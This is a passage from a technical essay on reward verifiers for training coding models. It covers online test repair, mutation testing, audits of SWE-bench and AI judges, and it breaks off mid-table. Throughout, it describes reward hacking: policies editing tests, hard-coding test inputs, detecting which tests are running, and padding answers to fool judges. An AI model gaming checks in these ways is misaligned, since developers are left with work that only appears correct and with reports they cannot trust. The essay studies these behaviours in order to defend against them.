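2. Automatic checks examine how each passing attempt ran, for example whether it changed the tests or read files with the answers.
3. When a check flags an attempt, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a repair to the task's environment or tests.
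4. The repair takes effect only if it keeps the task description and existing assertions, makes the flagged attempt fail, and still passes the reference solution and earlier unflagged attempts.
5. The system tries the same repair on similar tasks.

The table compares this with other methods. "Hacking in training" is the share of attempts that passed without being correct, averaged over 160 steps. The last two columns cover 120 new tasks that nobody had repaired. Pass@8 is the share of these tasks that the model truly solved at least once in eight attempts.

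| Method | Hacking in training | Hacking on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no countermeasure | 36.90% | 83.02% | 21.67% |
| penalty when an AI monitor suspects cheating from the full output | 39.55% | 86.88% | 24.17% |
| penalty based on the automatic checks | 0.14% | 0.00% | 38.33% |
| flagged attempts left out of the update | 0.23% | 0.10% | 40.00% |
| repair before training, one task at a time | 37.19% | 84.69% | 20.83% |
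| repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.31% | 41.67% |
| repair during training, one task at a time | 0.30% | 0.21% | 44.17% |
| repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0.00% | 46.67% |

Hacking did fall from 36.9% to 0.06%, but online repair was not necessary for this. A penalty based on the same checks also nearly eliminated hacking, and so did a single round of repairs before training, provided that the system copied the repairs to similar tasks.

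Online repair was better than the penalty at teaching the model to program. Lu and colleagues explain that the checks also flagged honest solutions that were merely slow, and the penalty removed the reward from more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. Under online repair, a false alarm doesn't reduce the attempt's reward. It also rarely leads to a bad repair, because such a repair would have to fail one correct program while passing others. In the two main online runs, the checks raised 448 false alarms, and the conditions in step 4 blocked every resulting repair.

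The advantage over repair before training is less certain. The 20 training runs cover about 20 methods and variants, so each had essentially one run, and a gap of five points is six tasks out of 120. When repairs took effect 50 steps late, Pass@8 fell to 39.17% although hacking stayed at 0.38%, which suggests that either early repairs matter or results vary a lot between runs. The model had also been trained on 3,000 examples of hacking beforehand, so it may have found the planted weaknesses sooner than an ordinary model would.

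Removing suspicious tasks worked badly. Deleting an obsolete test is often sensible after a developer has looked at it, but here a single flag was enough to remove a task. If a check wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions and a task has 16 honest solutions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. By step 55, only five of the 256 tasks remained, and average hacking over the run reached 44.6%.

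The timing of repairs also matters. In one run, Lu and colleagues began repairs with a model that had already learned to hack. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps because the repairs had closed the shortcuts there, but on new, unrepaired tasks it was still 85.7% at the end of the run.

### Should the verifier change with the policy?

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The Tencent experiment supports a weaker claim. Repairs made before training missed two of the eight types of weakness entirely, because the untrained policy never exploited them. Online repair fixed both once the policy began to exploit them. Yet when the fixed set of repairs was copied to similar tasks, hacking stayed at 0.05% for the whole run, even though those two types of weakness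 remained. A stronger model, or the same model trained for longer, might have exploited them.

Some verifiers don't need to change. A program that checks sums exactly, for example, works as well for a strong model as for a weak one. The Qwen Team's claim is more convincing for verifiers with gaps that a better policy can exploit, and most test suites for real software have such gaps.

Developers who change the verifier may fit it to whatever the policy does. *ReAssert* shows the extreme case. A verifier that kept rewriting its expected outputs to match the policy's would soon pass everything. The choice of what to review can cause a milder version of this problem. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find false rejects but doesn't check for false accepts on solved tasks. Developers who reviewed only failures would mostly loosen the tests,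 whereas online repair mostly tightens them because it reviews only passes.

The conditions on repairs in the Tencent method reduce this danger, since the task description stays fixed and known good solutions must still pass. But they assume that the repaired tests treat all correct solutions alike. For tasks with few tests, one of the method's checks runs passing attempts on new inputs and looks for disagreements. In the invoice task, before the client had a rule for ties, this check would find that one function puts C before B and another puts B before C. The repairing model could then add a test that stores the reference solution's output, B, C, A, and the function that returns C, B, A would fail. Because the description would be unchanged and the reference would still pass, the repair would be accepted unless an earlier accepted attempt had also put C first. A choice that the client never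 made would then become a requirement. On tasks with only two or three sample tests, such additions did reduce hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%, so they are worth having where the description determines the answer. Lu and colleagues accept that unclear descriptions may still need human review.

Developers can use regression testing on the verifier. They would keep a collection of correct and incorrect attempts, with verdicts that people have confirmed from the task description, and run every new version of the verifier on it. If a verdict changes, someone has to justify the change by identifying a mistake in the old verdict or a change in the client's requirement. The policy's repeated use of the same behavior would not be a valid reason. The collection needs different kinds of correct solutions, such as ones that list tied invoices in either order. Otherwise, the tests could miss a new version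 that wrongly rejects correct solutions that differ from the reference.

Rewards from different versions of a verifier also aren't comparable. A policy's average reward may fall after a repair because the check became stricter, or rise because somebody removed an unfair test, even though the policy hasn't changed. To tell whether the policy has improved, developers need to score it before and after on held-out tasks whose checks stay the same during the run.

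## Mutation testing: measuring what a verifier misses

A collection of attempts with confirmed verdicts can show that a new version of a verifier is worse than the old one, but not how many errors both versions miss. Software testers use mutation testing to estimate how many errors their tests miss. They plant errors in a correct program and count how many the tests catch.

### Code that runs and errors that get noticed

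The simplest measure of a test suite is its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, since a test can't find an error in code that never runs. But high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good, because code can run and produce a wrong result that no test checks. A suite's adequacy, meaning whether its tests would detect an error, is harder to determine.

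Suppose an agent writes the invoice function like this:

```python
def date(x):
    return (x.year, x.month, x.day)

def sort_invoices(invoices):
    out = []
    for new in invoices:
        i = 0
        while i < len(out) and date(out[i]) <= date(new):
            i = i + 1
        out.insert(i, new)
    return out
```

The function takes the invoices one at a time and inserts each one after all those already placed that are due on the same day or earlier. The only test uses the list A, B, C, where A is due on 3 March 2026 and B and C are due on 1 March 2026. It checks that the output contains three invoices and that their dates are in order. Every line runs, so coverage is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the test ignored the output.

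### Ten mutants of the invoice function

Mutation testing has four steps:

1. Start with a program that passes its tests.
2. Copy it and make one small change, such as replacing `<=` with `<` or deleting a line. The copy is a mutant, and the rule for making the change is a mutation operator.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise it survives.
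4. Repeat this for many mutants and inspect the survivors.

The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant gives the same output as the original program on every input, so no test can kill it. For example, replacing `i < len(out)` with `i != len(out)` changes nothing, because `i` goes up by one at a time and always reaches `len(out)` exactly. No algorithm can recognise all equivalent mutants, so people have to judge some of them.

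The table shows ten other mutants.

| Change | What the mutant does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `<` | reverses the order of tied invoices | passes |
| `<=` becomes `>=` | sorts with the latest date first | fails |
| `and` becomes `or` | crashes | fails |
| `i = 0` becomes `i = 1` | never moves the first invoice | fails |
| `i = i + 1` deleted | gets stuck in an endless loop | fails |
| `out.insert(i, new)` deleted | returns an empty list | fails |
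| `return out` becomes `return invoices` | returns the list unchanged | fails |
| `x.year` deleted | ignores the year | passes |
| `x.month` deleted | ignores the month | passes |
| `insert(i, new)` becomes `insert(i, invoices[0])` | returns copies of the first invoice | passes |

The first mutant's output differs from the original's, so it is not equivalent. But it only reorders ties, and the client didn't specify their order, so it is valid and shouldn't count against the test. The test kills six of the other nine mutants, a score of 67%. A test that ran the function but ignored its output would have the same coverage, but it would catch only the crash and the endless loop, a score of 22%.

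The surviving mutants show what to fix. Checking which invoices are in the output, not just how many, kills the mutant that returns copies. Adding a second list with invoices due on 20 December 2026, 15 January 2027 and 5 February 2027 kills the other two, and the score rises to 100%.

A tester who didn't notice that the first mutant is valid would calculate a score of 60% and might add a test that requires B before C. The score would go up, but the tests would now reject correct work. When the tests serve as a verifier, testers should therefore judge each mutant against the ground truth, not the original program's output. The share of wrong mutants that survive, here 33%, is then the false accept rate α for this set of errors. Testers can also run the tests on a set of valid variants and measure the share rejected, which is the false reject rate β for that set.

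### Do small planted errors stand for real ones?

Mutation testing depends on two assumptions. One is that programmers are competent, so a wrong program is usually "close" to a right one, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues put it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The other is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described this coupling effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection*.

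Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this on 357 real bugs from five Java programs. They counted a bug as coupled to mutants if a test that developers had added to expose the bug also killed mutants that the older tests had missed. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled in this way. Among automatically generated test suites, the mutation score also predicted whether a suite would find a real bug, and did so better than coverage in four of the five programs.

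The link is weaker for individual bugs. When a new test ran no additional code, it killed only two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults*, a study of 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, found that only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. A higher mutation score is therefore good evidence that one test suite is better than another, but a score of 90% doesn't mean the tests find 90% of real bugs.

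Some bugs have no counterpart among mutants. Just and colleagues found no suitable mutation operator for 63 of their bugs, or about 17%. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and in seven, the program contained extra code that had to be removed. Errors planted by hand can instead make a verifier look worse than it is. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while hand-planted errors seemed harder to detect than real ones.

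### Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified

Researchers can apply mutation testing to a verifier by planting errors in the reference solution and checking which ones the verifier passes. In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied 32 mutation operators to the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified and asked a language model for plausible mistakes. On 77% of the tasks, at least one altered fix passed all the tests. They then generated new tests and kept those that passed on the reference fix, failed on a surviving variant and remained valid when the code was rewritten without changing its behaviour. They found such tests for only 211 of the 500 tasks, so the 77% may include tasks where the surviving change was harmless. With the new tests, the success rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

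*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) found a larger effect. (Boxi Yu also led the work on UTBoost.) A language model first writes additional tests for each task, including tests for related code that the existing tests don't run. It then writes wrong fixes that still pass the tests, and more tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

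The initial AI-written tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Tests that extended coverage to code that had not run before raised the number only to 198, and tests based on planted errors raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as semantically incorrect, and they made three checks relevant to this claim. First, they inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required incidental details of the reference fix. In one, the developer had limited some displayed text to 42 characters, and the new test required every solution to do the same. They corrected these tests by hand. Almost a quarter of the rejected patches come from these 53 tasks, and excluding them leaves 1,683.

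Second, they compared the language models' labels for 100 planted errors with human labels and found 98% agreement. This supports the labels on the mutants, but it doesn't show that the agents' patches were wrong. Third, two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. The conference slides by Yu and colleagues list 46% as logic errors, 29% as incomplete fixes, and the rest as other types of error. But classifying errors isn't the same as checking, without knowing the test result, whether a patch has an error.

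In one of Yu and colleagues' main examples, a Django task asks for a new way to pass a password to a database program. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. The 25 agents' patches don't, so a new test with a numeric password rejects them. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the task doesn't mention numeric passwords. Gaps like this are also why Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't decide about most of the patches they inspected. The 19.78% is best understood as the share of patches that stricter tests reject, and some of those patches may only differ from the developer's fix on a point the task left open.

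### An audit that corrected itself

In the first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026), Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches and ran the existing tests on them. At least one incorrect patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (reported as 28.5%) and on 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents.

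But the audit had not checked that the passing patches were wrong. On three of the 14 tasks, the model had been asked for a wrong fix and had written the right one. Rajan published a correction in November, after running the patches and the reference fixes on the same inputs and comparing the results. The rate depends heavily on what counts as wrong:

| What counts as a wrong patch that passes | Tasks (of 49) | Share |
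|---|---|---|
| any passing patch from the attacking model | 14 | 29% |
| it behaves differently from the reference fix on some input | 11 | 22% |
| a person who read it judged it a hack | 8 | 16% |
| it behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 4 | 8% |

Some of the eight hacks are blatant. One patch checks the names of the functions currently running and changes its behaviour only when it finds particular tests among them. The three tasks counted in the 11 but not in the eight are less clear. In one, from Django, the developer changed how a function encodes special characters and updated a second function that decodes them. Rajan called three patches that changed only the first function "borderline", but Li and colleagues use a patch of this kind as their main example of a wrong fix.

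Rajan had not kept the patches for R2E-Gym, so the corrected count is only known to be between two and four of the 16 tasks. As indirect support for its results, the June version had also reported that 134 AI models passed the flagged tasks 14.1 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. The correction showed that randomly chosen tasks produce a gap that large 8% of the time.

The rate also depends on the attacker, so no single number describes how hackable a set of tasks is. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw part of the reference fix, 57.8% of the SWE-bench tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. Without that help, the figure was 32.0%. The 49 tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

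### Attacking and repairing a verifier before training

In 2026, several groups turned such attacks into a loop that runs before training. One model writes a wrong solution that passes, another writes a test that rejects it, and the two alternate until the first model can't find another such solution or the budget runs out. These systems all need a way to check that the attacking solution is really wrong and that the new test accepts correct work.

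The second condition often failed in Rajan's experiments. Of the 105 AI-written repair tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. One test required a function to decode special characters that it was supposed to encode. If such a test became part of the reward, every correct attempt at the task would fail.

Running each new test on the reference fix catches this mistake, but the test must also reject the attack. Rajan first used an AI judge to check this by reading the test. In the run without the check against the reference fix, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran the tests, only one repair worked. The later audit counts a repair only if the reference fix passes the new test and the attack fails it.

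Researchers can also fuzz a verifier by feeding it large numbers of altered outputs. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as scaling numbers, shuffling rows or adding noise. This produced 780 wrong outputs without using a language model. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a result whose locations had all been replaced with "not a number".

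### When the policy chooses the errors

Mutants are a sample of ordinary mistakes. A test suite's score on them stays the same throughout training, but the policy's mistakes change. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of wrong mutants and, at first, 95% of the policy's wrong attempts. If 2% of attempts at a task are correct, then 4.9% are wrong but accepted. Under the earlier assumptions about errors that repeat, 2/6.9 = 29% of attempts are correct when training ends. By then, the verifier passes almost all of the policy's wrong attempts, though its mutation score is still 95%.

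A policy can also make mistakes that are not close to any correct program. The two improved invoice tests kill all nine wrong mutants, but they would pass a function that returns the right answers for the two test lists and nothing for any other list. Rajan found an attack like this on SWE-bench Pro V2, where a program that should rewrite database queries was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Standard mutation operators change or delete code but don't add special cases like these. The seven bugs that Just and colleagues traced to unwanted extra code are the closest human equivalent, and no mutants were coupled to them.

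The coupling effect is also a finding about human programmers' bugs, so it needs checking again for each new source of errors. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about deep-learning software, where researchers had long used mutants without testing whether they resembled real faults. For policies in training, the obvious test would be whether verifiers with higher mutation scores also accept less wrong work late in training.

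Developers can avoid the assumption by collecting errors from the policy itself, as Chuyifei Zhang did on MBPP. Rajan applied the idea to published training data and confirmed wrong fixes in 324 of 5,016 trajectories from SWE-smith (6.5%) and 9 of 384 attempts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces (2.3%). These patches had earned reward, so they are better evidence of what training reinforces than attacks from a model that was told to cheat.

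They are hard to recognise. On the benchmark DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from five leading models with the reference solutions. Of these, 542 behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions specified. Two AI reviewers both called 47 of those wrong, and a stricter AI review confirmed 12. No person labelled any of these cases, so the true number of wrong patches could be higher or lower.

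The three sources of errors also expose different gaps. An attacking model had already broken nine of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, and the 12 wrong patches came from tasks it had not broken. On the scientific tasks, an AI agent spent up to an hour attacking each grader and succeeded on none of the 61 it finished. Those 61 included four of the five graders that had accepted damaged outputs. Rajan explains that attacks look for shortcuts a policy could take, while mutation finds loose tolerances and parts of the output the grader never reads.

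Planted errors, like those in Abrich's audit of AppWorld, take little effort to create and show which part of a check is weak, so they are most useful while developers are building a verifier. Attacks are better at finding hard-coded answers and other shortcuts before the policy does, but a failed attack is weak evidence of safety because a stronger attacker may succeed.

Sampling from the policy has to continue during training because the policy's mistakes change, and only its own samples reflect those changes. If 1% of accepted attempts use some shortcut, a random sample of 300 accepted attempts has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

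## People and AI models as judges

A planted error or an attack reveals a gap in a verifier only if someone can tell that the program the verifier accepted is wrong. When no automated oracle can tell, a person has to judge, and software engineers call the effort this takes the "human oracle cost".

### The cost of a human verdict

Barr and colleagues divide this effort into writing oracles and judging results. Testers can reduce it by using fewer and shorter tests, or by making each judgement easier. Random text is hard to judge because a person first has to work out what the program should do with it. Afshan, McMinn and Stevenson used a language model to help generate more readable text, and people judged the results faster and more accurately. Pastore and colleagues found that paid workers on the internet could do the judging, but the workers needed a clear explanation of the problem and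 enough documentation to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Such savings help a tester who has a few hundred results to read. But one pass through the questions in *DeepSeekMath* requires about nine million verdicts, which at ten minutes each would take one person about 800 years of work. People can therefore judge only a small sample of a policy's attempts, and developers need a faster way to judge the rest.

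### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study that compared human verdicts with test results. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into the project, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier.

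The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

Some of the rejected changes had passed the tests even though they either didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked, but their code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. The task descriptions didn't state these standards, and tests of a program's behaviour can't check most of them.

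Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept bad ones. If they also accepted some bad changes, the models did worse than the adjusted figure suggests. The 32% isn't all chance, because a project's standards may have risen since it merged the change. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections must have been minor. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error doesn't account for this uncertainty.

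METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better work. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise a change after feedback. Current models may do better anyway.

Such reviewers would be a noisy but usable source of reward. If they rejected good work purely at random, the errors would slow training without reversing its direction. But the policy would learn a maintainer's lasting preferences. A developer would want that if the preference is a project convention, but not if it is one reviewer's quirk.

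### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives each answer a score *r* and usually predicts that a person will prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. An AI judge needs no such training. It is a general language model that receives the question, the answer and instructions, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early account of the method, describes judges that compare two answers and judges that score one at a time. Comparing every pair in a group of 64 attempts would take 2,016 verdicts. Scoring each attempt separately takes only 64 verdicts but can miss small differences.

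Both kinds of model can serve as what Barr and colleagues call a probabilistic oracle. In their definition, such an oracle is sound if it favours acceptance by a clear margin only when the work is acceptable, and complete if it does so whenever the work is acceptable. A tester can then reduce chance errors by asking several times and taking the majority verdict. If a judge is right 60% of the time on some answer, and each verdict is independent, the majority of 101 verdicts is right about 98% of the time. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time on that answer, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and a tester may mistake the judge's consistent bias for certainty.

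*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Its examples of bias include a preference for long answers, flattery and assurances that the answer is correct. A bias that raises every answer's score equally does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. But if the bias favours some answers over others, training can raise the score while the true quality stays the same or falls.

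Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are unbiased. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested how well language models judge whether an article supports its summary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed only 73% of the time. None of the language models matched the human labels on more than 74% of summaries, and a model trained for this task did better. Gehrmann suggests that the two models rely on similar features, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

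An accurate judge can still be of little use for training a policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore also measures how often a judge gives every attempt in a group the same reward, because a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

### Judging web pages by using them

Tests can't tell whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen Team uses AI judges in *The Verification Horizon*. The "static" judge reads the page's code, looks at screenshots and works through a checklist of about 26 items per task. Its ranking of eight models on 671 tasks was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91, but it agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides many wrong verdicts in the ranking, but a reward depends on a single verdict.

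With static judges as the reward, the policy learned to write longer and longer styling code and scripts, which raised its score. The team's interactive judge works differently:

1. A model reads the page's structure and the checklist, then plans a series of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores the recording and the code against the checklist.

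With this judge, the policy scored higher on test tasks and its output stayed about the same length. The Qwen Team attributes this to rewarding how the page behaves and not its source code. That can be only part of the explanation, because the judge still reads the code, but the recording gives it evidence that extra code can't easily improve. The model plans all the actions in advance, so the judge may miss a fault that shows up only when somebody reacts to an unexpected result.

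Human ratings support the interactive judge too. When the team used it to pick the best of four pages as training examples, the model's score on a human-rated benchmark rose from 78 to 84. But picking one page in four is a much weaker test of the judge than a long training run.

### Users' reactions as verdicts

People judge a coding assistant's work in the course of using it. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its company used an assistant in their daily work. An AI judge labelled each reply from the engineer as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous answer. It had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, since satisfied users mostly go straight on to their next request.

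A neutral reply resembles an oracle's "unknown", because the engineer may have been satisfied or may not have noticed a bug. The team trained a model to make well-received answers more likely and badly received ones less likely, and to imitate answers that drew neutral replies as ordinary text. This model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the answers alike. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Dropping the badly received answers lowered the average on three SWE-bench editions from 41.8% to 37.2%. The team concludes that even those answers contain a lot worth learning.

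It also describes users as fairly robust judges because they care whether the work is useful. This experiment can't confirm that, because the engineers reacted before training began, so the policy couldn't influence them. A policy that earned reward from live reactions might learn to leave bugs where users don't look, or to report success confidently.

### An agent that fooled its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent in training fooled an AI judge. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents run errands in simulated phone apps. Whenever an agent's action changes something, the verifier compares that action with a list of reference actions. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while an AI judge compares free text, such as the wording of a message, with the reference. The verifier also checks order and timing.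 The number of calls to each tool must match, so an agent that sent a payment request twice would fail.

Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a reward. On tasks where the only action to check was a message containing the answer, the agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex text that looked like code. In their example, the judge passed a message that contained no meaningful information. They added the same check of message style to every task, and the exploit didn't return in later runs.

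They tested the verifier by altering reference actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, which amounts to mutation testing with some valid variants included. Such tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought of, so they also tested it on 450 real attempts that they had labelled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same language model all the actions and criteria at once and asked for a verdict.

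| | Full verifier | AI judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| agreement with the human labels | 98% | 72% |
| passed attempts that were correct | 99% | 53% |
| correct attempts that passed | 95% | 83% |

These figures imply that about 31% of the attempts were correct. The false accept rate α was therefore about 33% for the judge alone and below 1% for the full verifier. The same model judged far better when ordinary code checked everything that had an exact answer and the model only compared short texts with a reference. But the 450 attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the verifier resists an agent that trains against it.

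### Asking a model whether the answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model without reference answers. The model solves a mathematics problem, and an evaluator, which can be the same model, is given the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes". When Qwen3-4B-Base evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when it was trained with reference answers.

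With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, as one would expect if the models share errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a hack spreads beyond the training set if it is tied to a form of answer, but not if it is tied to one particular answer. Assurances of correctness are tied to a form, since they can be added to the answer to any question.

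Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the true answer on a small share of the problems. With 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. These shares are surprisingly small, given that Egashira and colleagues needed a correct checker on every second step to prevent their collapse. The logarithm in the reward may explain part of the difference. If empty assurances raise the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, the reward rises by only about 0.1. If the evaluator knows the true answer and the probability drops from 90% to 0.1%, the reward falls by 6.8. Rentschler and Roberts don't divide by the standard deviation, so this penalty keeps its full size.

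An evaluator can also reward qualities that an answer key misses. In another experiment, the model saw the true answer next to each problem during training and a random answer during the test. Models rewarded only for correct answers had learned to rely heavily on the answer they were shown, and argued for it even when it was wrong. When the reward depended on whether the reasoning led logically from the question to an answer, the model ignored the random answer and got over 80% of the problems right.

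### How many true labels a judge can save

Developers also need to measure how accurate a policy has become. They could have an AI judge score a large number of answers and have people label a small sample. A simple estimate of the policy's accuracy is then

(average judge score on all the unlabelled answers) + (average of true score minus judge score on the labelled ones).

The second term corrects the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how many human labels this can save when all scores are 0 or 1. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, people must still label a fraction 1 − ρ² of the answers they would need to label without the judge, even with unlimited judge scores and the best weighting. No other unbiased method can do better when the answers to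 label are chosen at random.

They then prove that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. Such a judge can therefore cut the number of labels by at most half.

High agreement with the truth doesn't help much, because a judge can achieve it without telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, three judges that approve every answer will each agree with the truth 90% of the time.

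| What the judge does | ρ² | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| passes every answer | 0 | 1,000 |
| passes half of the wrong answers and fails 5.6% of the correct ones | 0.20 | 802 |
| passes no wrong answers and fails 11.1% of the correct ones | 0.44 | 556 |

In experiments with real models, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged much weaker ones. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

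Without true labels, a judge can even get a ranking backwards. Suppose a judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. If the models under test are right wherever the judge is right, any further correct answer they give contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score. In a less extreme case, Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models of the time using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions in a general knowledge test. The ranking changed substantially. A policy rewarded for matching such a judge's answers would lose reward whenever it was right and the judge was wrong.

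The limit concerns measuring accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the finding that true answers on 1% of problems mostly kept training from going wrong. But a developer needs about 3,460 labels to measure a policy's accuracy to within one percentage point when it is near 90%. A judge no better than the policy could reduce that to about 1,730 at best.

### When is checking easier than producing?

Dorner and colleagues' limit no longer applies if judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, it could in principle save up to a factor of 20. The savings therefore depend heavily on whether checking is easier, as people in computing have traditionally assumed.

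Rentschler and Roberts offer some support for that assumption. They found that changing the evaluator affected accuracy less than changing the model in training, as expected if several models can check answers they couldn't reliably produce. Small specialised judges can also do well on narrow tasks. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old model with 550 million parameters that rates translations. On difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, it picked the better one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. But on Chinese-to-English translations, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

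The Qwen Team holds that for coding agents, reliably checking code is now harder than writing it, a reversal of the old assumption. It had an AI agent choose the best of up to four versions of a whole software project, which other models had written from a description, with the original project's tests as the standard. The agent often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired the code before grading it or excused failing tests. Better instructions raised its success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed ones lowered it to 59.6%. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* cites work by Krumdick and colleagues in which AI judges without a reference answer struggled on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

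Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge has to establish. A judge can reject a program after finding one fault, but accepting it means ruling out every fault that matters. It is easy to see that an invoice is missing from a list, but noticing that a sorting function ignores the year takes the right test input. Judging is easier when there is something to check the work against, such as the reference actions in Gaia2, a page running in a browser or a formal proof. A judge that has only the finished work may have to redo much of the task.

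## The argument for transfer, premise by premise

Software testers used specifications, metamorphic relations, older versions and human judges long before anyone trained AI on their verdicts. People seldom write out the argument for carrying these methods over, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A reward function is a test oracle.
2. A better oracle therefore makes a better reward.
3. A wrong verdict costs about the same in testing and in training.
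4. Somebody reads the verdicts and notices when they make no sense.
5. Each verdict concerns only the piece of work it judges.

If all five premises were true, a developer could pick the best available oracle, turn its verdicts into numbers and start training. Each is partly true but needs a correction before it holds for training.

### "Unknown" has to become a number

An oracle, as Barr and colleagues define it, may have no verdict on some behaviour, but a reward function has to assign a number to every attempt used in an update. A designer who leaves undecided attempts out is still, in effect, scoring them. In GRPO, an attempt with exactly the average reward has an advantage of zero, so leaving an attempt out has about the same effect as giving it the average reward.

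Suppose a verifier shows that 30% of a policy's attempts at a task are correct and 30% are wrong. It can't classify the other 40%, half of which are correct. The table shows where training ends under the same assumptions as the earlier example of errors that repeat.

| How the reward treats "unknown" | Confirmed correct | Undecided | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 30% | 40% | 50% |
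| as a pass | 43% | 57% | 71% |
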